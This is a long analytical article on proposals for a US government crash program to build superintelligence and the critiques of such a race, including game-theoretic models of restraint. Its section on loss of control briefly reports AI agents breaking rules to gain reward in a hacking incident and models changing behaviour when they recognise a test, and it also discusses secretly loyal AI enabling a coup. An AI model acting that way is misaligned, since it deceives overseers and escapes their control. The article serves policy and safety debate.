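# Critiques of a Manhattan Project for AGI

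## The proposal for a national AGI project

A national AGI project is a government-led crash program to build artificial general intelligence, or something stronger, before any rival state does. Its advocates usually model it on the Manhattan Project, the wartime US program that built the first atomic bombs. The idea reached a wide audience in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast such a project in a book-length essay that June, and a commission that advises the US Congress listed it first among its recommendations in November. Both saw China as the rival. Critics argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose, and some propose that states deter one another from attempting such a project.

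Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The military argument for a national project rests mainly on ASI, with AGI as the stage that leads to it. Advocates expect ASI to give its holder a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead so large that the holder could overcome every rival, including by defeating their nuclear deterrents. Better aircraft and software might win a state a conventional war, but they would not give it this advantage, because a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy its cities in return. Loss of control means that people cannot constrain or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions. It threatens the state that builds the system as much as its rivals.

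### The wartime model

The Manhattan Project grew out of fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. As Aschenbrenner recounts in *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, the physicist Leo Szilard drafted the warning letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the government committee that followed did little at first, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, nine months after the British government had concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The US Army then ran it under General Leslie Groves, while Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue against an AI equivalent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), put its scale at about 0.4% of US GDP. Most members of Congress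 did not know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only on becoming president in 1945. Proponents of an AI version want to copy the heavy state funding, the gathering of leading scientists on a closed site, the protection against spies and the single chain of command, but Aschenbrenner would keep Congress informed and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials.

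### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for seeking outside comments on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. On 4 June he released the 165-page "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" and launched an investment fund devoted to AGI, so he has a financial stake in part of what he predicts.

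Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the speed of recent progress. OpenAI's language models went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, which he likens to going from a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-schooler. The introduction to *Situational Awareness* (reposted by BMann Consulting) traces the improvement to three causes. The first two are computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, which each grew by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they multiplied the effective computing power behind the best models by about ten each year, or ten thousand over four years. The third is "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. If the trends held, he thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

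Some early reviewers criticized this forecast. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the case against a national project does not depend on that objection, and the project's best-known critics are willing to suppose that ASI is within reach.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AGI could do the work of AI researchers and a company that has one such system can run many copies of it. He imagines a hundred million copies automating AI research and making a decade's progress in a year, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one. He expects this "intelligence explosion" to start in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to arrive in 2030.

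Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", in the words of the chapter summaries that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) posted for a talk he gave. He thinks a lead of months could decide a conflict, and that the whole existing US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The threats he lists include superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them. These are conjectures about weapons that nobody has built. The drone example matters most to the argument, because a lead would not be fully decisive if the other side's nuclear forces survived.

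Aschenbrenner also argues that private companies cannot keep such a system safe from theft. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, has the model, and he thinks no startup can withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, guarded data centres, and work inside a SCIF, a sealed facility where US officials handle classified material. He thinks these security needs alone are nearly enough to make a government project necessary.

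He has other reasons for wanting the state in charge. One is that a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and military custom have long restrained those who control the armed forces. Rebecca Gibbons shares some of this worry about executives but finds the nuclear precedent less comforting. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a US president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, an arrangement most Americans dislike, so putting a weapon under the government does not by itself spread the power to use it.

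Aschenbrenner's other reason is safety. Competing companies may rush through the intelligence explosion, while a single project well ahead of its rivals could "spend some of our lead" on making its systems controllable. The argument depends on that lead, which he recognizes might be fragile. In one of his imagined dilemmas, officials have ambiguous signs that the next system may go wrong and are considering delaying its training by three months when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A government project would change who makes that choice, but someone would still have to make it.

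Aschenbrenner concludes from these steps that the US government will take charge. He expected Washington to become more alarmed around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration of what AI could do or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies. He expected the government's effort, which he calls The Project, to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He thinks it is more likely to be a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government than an outright nationalisation. The companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts and work with the Pentagon roughly as the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. Companies would be free to develop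 civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

Aschenbrenner also wants a close alliance of democracies, modeled on the secret Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. He would offer a wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against them offensively, if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. The United States would enforce the arrangement where necessary. The leading state would be offering this bargain from a position of strength, and the other countries would have to trust its promise.

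Aschenbrenner presents The Project mainly as a forecast. His main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". Yet he also calls it "the only sane one" among the available options, and this recommendation rests partly on the forecast. If a government project is inevitable, only its timing is open, and he infers that sooner is better because officials would have time to prepare and to secure the laboratories before their secrets were stolen. A reader who thinks the project avoidable has no reason to accept that inference. A widely read prediction of this sort might also help bring the project about. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would run it competently, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out how it could.

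### The commission's recommendation

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) endorsed the idea. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, but the commission cannot set policy. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and they counted this among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations.

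The commissioners spelled out two measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them, though the commission named no sum. The secretary of defence would also give items that the AI industry needs a "DX Rating", the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. Like Aschenbrenner, the commission envisioned a program that works through private firms. Neither measure addresses how to keep the finished system under human control or protect it from spies, which were two of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for involving the government.

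The commission's target is also higher than the term AGI suggests. Aschenbrenner, as Kannegieter summarises him, uses the term for AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The commission defines it as AI that at least equals people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to the usual meaning of artificial superintelligence (ASI), so arguments against racing to ASI apply to the commission's proposal even though it never uses that term.

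The chapter on emerging technologies in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission report justifies a race on the general ground that the country that secures a lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favor. The commissioners judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and had an advantage in advanced chips, while China was advancing quickly. The military uses of AI listed in their key findings on China included unmanned vehicles, data processing and decision-making. These findings make a fair case for staying ahead, but a weaker one for a crash program to build a machine smarter than any human, since none of those uses requires one.

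Keeping a general technological lead and racing to ASI are different policies, and most critics attack only the race. A country can protect its lead by controlling exports of advanced chips, funding research, securing its networks and buying good AI for its armed forces. The commission's report also contains several proposals of this sort, including more staff to enforce export controls and a joint task force on limiting China's access to advanced technology. Such a lead is a matter of degree, and the other side may resent it but can tolerate it and try to catch up. Advocates of a race to ASI say it aims at a point after which catching up would no longer be possible. Outsiders cannot always tell which policy a country is pursuing, because both use the same chips and data centres. The commission makes the distinction less clear by describing the purpose of its program as "U.S. AGI leadership".

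### Where matters stood in December 2026

As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known government program to build ASI. Private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, lead the field, and their chief executives decide when to release new models. Officials have been more willing to invoke the Manhattan Project than to copy its structure. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds that analysts have compared AI to fifty or more things, and that the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed.

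The Genesis Mission comes closest in its rhetoric. President Trump established it in November 2025 with an executive order that likens its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. However, its purpose is to apply AI to research, not to build ASI. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes a national effort to use AI to speed up scientific discovery and strengthen US leadership in the field.

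Two steps in June 2026 brought the security agencies closer to the companies. An executive order made it US policy to promote AI innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). It also set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency does the testing, but developers take part voluntarily. The same month, Trump signed a memorandum on AI that directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology to their needs, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In both cases,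 the government tests or buys systems that others build.

The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts on AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, as reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is not a program to build ASI either, although its name sounds much more like the project that Aschenbrenner foresaw. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and an executive order directed the executive branch to adopt it, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

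Its early work confirms this. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on risk from the president's science advisers. The period ends in mid-February 2027. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the Force's leaders, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The Force is also responsible for following up a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". When the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised the policy of working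 with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Classified testing and incident reports draw the national security agencies into the development of AI, roughly when Aschenbrenner said they would begin to take an interest. His forecast goes much further, to merged laboratories, a guarded site, trillions in public money and the government "at the helm". None of that has publicly happened. He gave dates as late as 2028, so the forecast could still come true, and the United States could still choose differently, as his critics want.

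## How a race could endanger the state that runs it

A month after the commission reported, Katzke and Futerman (2024) published *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the race to ASI. They accept the premises of the race's advocates but argue that those premises make the race dangerous for the state that runs it, even if that state is ahead.

One premise is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. Katzke and Futerman therefore focus on ASI rather than AGI, whose benefits might spread through many economies, as those of industrialisation did, and leave rivals roughly level. The other premise is that governments understand what ASI could do and act rationally to survive. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race. The paper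 defends neither premise, so its argument works only against people who already accept both, as most advocates of a national project do.

### War

If ASI removed China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China's security would depend on American goodwill. Katzke and Futerman argue that a Chinese government expecting this would have reason to attack before the US finished its project. In this scenario, a later attack would be too late, because a decisive advantage is one that China could not deter.

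China might launch a limited preventive attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a small nuclear strike, in the hope that Washington, which also wants to avoid a nuclear war, would limit its reply. Some advocates of racing have given rivals cause for alarm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

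On this account the danger would disappear if the rival did not grasp what ASI could do, if the United States could hide its progress, or if the rival expected to win. Katzke and Futerman think none of these conditions would help the case for racing. A rival that does not grasp the importance of ASI is not racing to build it, so the United States would have no defensive reason to race either. This reply does not fully settle the matter, because a government might want to finish before its rival noticed, but a national crash program would probably alert the rival. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical review of his essay, makes the related argument that describing AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world he claims only to describe.

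In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A rival may therefore not recognize the threat, which makes a preventive attack less likely. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

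The project would be hard to keep secret because a rival could watch its energy use, construction sites, supply chains and researchers. The original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite wartime controls. A rival would have little reason to attack if it expected to win, but it would expect to win only if the race were close and both sides were putting nearly everything into speed. In such a race, the state would not have the lead that Aschenbrenner wants it to use for safety.

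Better security against Chinese espionage reduces one danger and increases another. If spies can get into the project, China can keep pace and the United States gains no decisive lead, but if they cannot, China may decide that it has to attack. Aschenbrenner wants intense surveillance and a single guarded site, but the surveillance may put off talented researchers, and having all the work in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

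In 2025, theft looked the more likely outcome. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, cites research in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that put the leading companies years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers. But Brundage points out that a state that steals a model still needs the computing power to adapt and run it. China could therefore have copies of American models and still fear falling behind.

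Katzke and Futerman cite a war game called Intelligence Rising to support the claim that losers attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the game held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the basic game, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research eventually leads to "radically transformative AI", the paper's term for systems at about the level of AGI, and a dice roll usually helps decide whether the result is safe.

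Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. When the two states negotiated under time pressure near the end, they usually failed to reach satisfactory terms, and hasty agreements often broke down into cyber or armed conflict. Katzke and Futerman quote the designers' explanation that a losing state will probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protects its autonomy, because it could see the winner's deployment as a threat to its existence. The facilitators came to regard an agreement on autonomy as critical to a good outcome.

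The game is weak evidence about real governments. Three of the paper's authors helped design it, refereed the sessions and reported their own impressions. They had standard written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and one purpose of the game is to teach people about that risk. The authors' summary gives no figure for how often players attacked. Still, players who were losing repeatedly used the reasoning that Katzke and Futerman attribute to a rival state.

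### Loss of control

Katzke and Futerman argue that if ASI would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be more harmful, because a system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the state that built it. This would raise the risk however hard ASI is to control, a question on which they take no position.

If the premise is true, loss of control is also more likely. To be decisive, the leading system would have to beat existing armies and every other advanced AI system of its time, including any coalition of them. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the result coming and could copy, steal or attack before the gap grew too wide. A decisive lead would therefore probably come from very fast progress, such as the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects. Such progress leaves little time for safety work. Methods that control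 one generation may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have to invent replacements quickly. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

Some advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need powerful systems, both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of ability before better ones replace them. They will therefore have learned less about safety by the time systems reach any given level. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, and a project that cannot risk stopping gains little from a test that finds it.

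A government might accept the risk knowingly. Katzke and Futerman imagine US officials who see a 10% chance that building ASI will lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the US holds back. If the officials regard Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, as a state concerned only with its own survival might, they will go ahead.

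Physicists on the original Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he said, than to risk the end of mankind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Even a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is imperfect, because the physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn and nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control of ASI. That uncertainty also makes it easier for a government in a hurry to settle on a convenient estimate.

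Aschenbrenner replies that the United States could spend part of its lead on safety and use the rest to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they say the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

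This last objection applies to one administration, and another might behave differently. The objection about war is more serious for Aschenbrenner because it concerns the lead itself. A state could slow down if it were two years ahead and safe from theft and attack, but a larger lead gives its rival more reason to steal or attack. The decision to slow down would also fall to officials who had justified the project by the danger of coming second.

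Developers have had trouble containing systems well short of ASI. As evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, Rendall and colleagues cite August 2026 reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cite a 2026 incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute. They cite OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model as evidence that leading systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour. A guarded government site might do better, but it would employ many of the same researchers and start from the same methods.

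Competition already affects how much caution companies promise. Brundage observes in the Perry World House volume that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. Aschenbrenner could fairly cite this as support for merging the companies into a single project. A merger would end the race among American companies, but the race with China would continue, and the state would then face the pressure to relax safeguards.

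### Power at home

Even if the project avoided a war and kept its system under control, a small number of people, perhaps a project leader or part of the security establishment, would command something stronger than any army. Katzke and Futerman argue that this group would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States as well as over China, which would make a successful coup far more likely. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with such a system, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it.

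Aschenbrenner prefers to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" and would trust the US constitution's existing checks and balances to restrain whoever is in charge. Those checks depend on people. A president who wants to defy the courts needs soldiers, police and civil servants to go along, and some of them may refuse. An obedient ASI could do their work instead. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the system itself would have to refuse unconstitutional orders, much as a soldier should refuse illegal ones. Designing a system to do that is partly a problem of law and political philosophy, and a race leaves little time to solve it. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon describes a related worry from a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, that AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person and outsiders might not detect this until that person used them.

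Haste and secrecy would weaken checks on power even before anyone attempted a coup. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation and public debate are slow and require information that a secret project withholds. By the time the public understood what the government had built, the project's managers might already have decided who would control it and on what terms. Keeping Congress informed, as Aschenbrenner wants, would help a little, but secret briefings for a few members cannot replace open debate.

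Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would remain democratic after winning the race. This is a good reason not to race to build ASI. It does not answer Aschenbrenner's narrower point that a chief executive with sole control of ASI would be worse than a government, which still matters if someone is going to build it.

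The risk of dictatorship at home also trades off against the risk of losing control of AI, because a dictator could make good use of an ASI that obeyed perfectly but not of one that obeyed nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore suggest that evidence against one risk may be evidence for the other, so better prospects for controlling AI would not make a race safe.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

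Fearon rejects the premise that both sides share, arguing in the Perry World House volume that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do that, it would have to enable either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time, and the enemy could add decoys. Thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody could rehearse the operation, so an attacker could not reliably estimate its chances. Cyberattacks might disable some weapons for a time, but a threatened state can isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed codes. A defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, as well as bombs that a desperate state had smuggled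 into its enemy's cities or hidden on the seabed.

North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons makes invading it too dangerous. Fearon infers from this that even massive economic growth from AI would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon admits that these measures would fail against an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders. But he thinks useful discussion of policy becomes impossible if people may imagine any power that physics allows. He also argues that racing for such powers would make no sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare humans speculating about what ASI could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument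 is more convincing where the obstacle is missing information or the lack of a test, because more intelligence would not remove it. It is weaker if AI advances too fast for other states to build the countermeasures in time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any state could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. If AI improves in many small steps, a state many steps ahead might dominate, but a state one step ahead might not. Rivals could catch up by stealing model weights or training their own systems on the leader's outputs, and could slow the leader through sabotage or attack. New weapons would also need factories, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

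One objection is that an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. They answer that an explosion would also make loss of control more likely, and that if control were lost, no state would hold the advantage. They do not regard any of this as conclusive. Their answer also does not rule out that a state could go through an intelligence explosion and stay in control, as advocates of racing hope.

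They use illustrative scores to show how these doubts affect the decision to race. In the view they criticize, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the score for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the score for racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it still does better to race if its rival does. Only the order of the scores matters. They don't lower the score for racing alone to account for the chance that the state loses control of its own system. Doing so would strengthen their case.

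### If the premise fails

If winning the race would not give the winner a decisive advantage, the argument for a crash program is much weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the race would then have no finish line. The losers could resist the winner together and perhaps catch up later. Advanced AI would still bring wealth and better weapons, which are good reasons to protect a general technological lead but do not justify a serious risk of war or of losing control.

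The critique would also be weaker, because a rival that expected to keep its nuclear deterrent would have much less reason to attack. It might still attack if it misjudged the technology, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. Katzke and Futerman could no longer infer unusually fast progress from the premise, so that part of their argument about control would fail. But an AI system could do catastrophic harm without being able to disarm China, and rushing would still leave less time for safety work.

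The danger to democracy depends least on the premise that AGI could defeat a nuclear power. Unlike China, Congress, the courts and the voters cannot threaten nuclear retaliation, so a system much too weak to defeat China might still be strong enough to let a few people rule the country that built it.

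## Whether two rivals could both hold back

If a race is likely to end in war, loss of control or dictatorship, both governments would do better to stay out of it. Some advocates of a national project accept this and still want to race, because they expect China to build ASI whatever the United States does. Whether restraint could last depends on what each state would do if it believed its rival was holding back.

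### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the AI race has this structure, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, because it could then win alone. No agreement to hold back could therefore last.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is stable too, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

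The table shows what one state gets from each outcome. The prisoner's dilemma scores come from the view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize, and the trust dilemma scores come from Katzke and Futerman.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman's printed table matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Under the usual convention, which puts the row player's payoff first, a state that holds back alone gets 2, one that races alone gets 0, and neither would ever have a reason to race.

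Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p, since the state gets nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/9. With these payoffs, a state can do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

The threshold is low because mutual restraint scores 10. If it scored 3, which would still make it the best outcome, p would have to exceed 1/2. If it scored 2.1, the state would have to be about 91% sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. The game keeps its structure in that case, but the states need far more trust. The scores are illustrative, so 1/9 is not an estimate of how much trust Washington needs.

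The officials in their other example build ASI because they prefer a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% risk that China builds it. But the example leaves out war and domestic takeover, which Katzke and Futerman also count among the dangers of a race. Suppose, for illustration, that building adds an independent 15% risk of one of these, and that the officials consider it just as bad. The total risk of building is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5%, which makes holding back safer. Any added risk above about 11% would be enough. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to less than 10% would also make holding back safer, even without the added risk.

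### The temptation to win alone

The score of 2 for racing alone is the easiest to dispute. A state whose rival had stopped would have no close competitor, so it would have time to be careful. If its government scored racing alone at 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman keep the score low because they think even a lone racer risks attack, loss of control and dictatorship. Other researchers have modeled how large such dangers must be before restraint becomes stable.

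*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two equal countries racing to build AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict.

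Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds the cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which is a type of coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating gains a country 2, so mutual caution is stable when c is above 2. The gain is always less than half of A − B, because a cautious country already has an even chance against a cautious rival.

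Even when racing is very dangerous, both countries may race if each expects the other to. In this model the danger is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country that holds back while its rival races lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The case for holding back would be stronger if two racers were more dangerous than one.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat deters less as AGI gets closer, because if a country cheats and wins the race, there are no later rounds in which to punish it. An agreement made while AGI still seems distant would therefore have a better chance of lasting.

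Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a moratorium on ASI between two states that may differ in capability. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model has four main variables:

- the capability gap between the states;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
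- the cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- uncertainty about the technology, σ, which makes the stronger state's victory less certain.

A state that pauses takes every precaution and has a safety level, s, of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The paper bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers but acknowledges that such surveys are very uncertain.

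The formulas in their appendix give the cost at which a state changes its choice. Let b = (1 − s)/σ, using the racing value of s, and let q be the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1.

It will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × q − 1.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, the outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as the win is good, both states race, an outcome called Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, in Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. Above about 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that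 is less sure what it would gain by racing has less reason to take the risk.

The remaining outcome, Subversion, occurs when one state is far ahead. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it can reasonably pause even if its rival races. But the weaker state will race against a pausing leader unless catastrophe is about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. A large American lead might therefore make the United States more willing to stop and China less willing.

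These results depend on the assumed 15% risk from racing. At 5%, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious cost, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not establish that any government values avoiding a catastrophe several times as much as winning.

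Neither model represents a lasting halt, because exactly one country always develops AGI in the RAND model, and one of the two pausing states still wins safely in the moratorium model. Both therefore show when rivals would proceed carefully, and proceeding carefully is easier to accept than giving up ASI altogether.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models a full halt, in which nobody builds ASI and nothing changes. Let v be the value of winning and d the size of the loss if AI destroys humanity. Building ASI alone becomes worse than halting when the chance of that loss exceeds v/(v + d). If the loss is as large as the gain, the threshold is 50%, and if it is nine times as large, the threshold is 10%. The formula leaves out the harm from losing to a rival, so Washington's fear of a Chinese victory affects how much assurance it needs that China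 will hold back, but gives it no reason to race against a China that has stopped. One reader replied that leaders who expect ASI to save them from ageing and death may value winning far more than the argument supposes.

### Whether China is racing

A state in a prisoner's dilemma races whatever it believes about its rival, but in a trust dilemma its choice depends on that belief, so a false report that China is racing could start a real race. Futerman made this criticism of Aschenbrenner in 2024, a few months before *The Manhattan Trap* appeared, because Aschenbrenner's essay presents China as the threat to American survival. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity".

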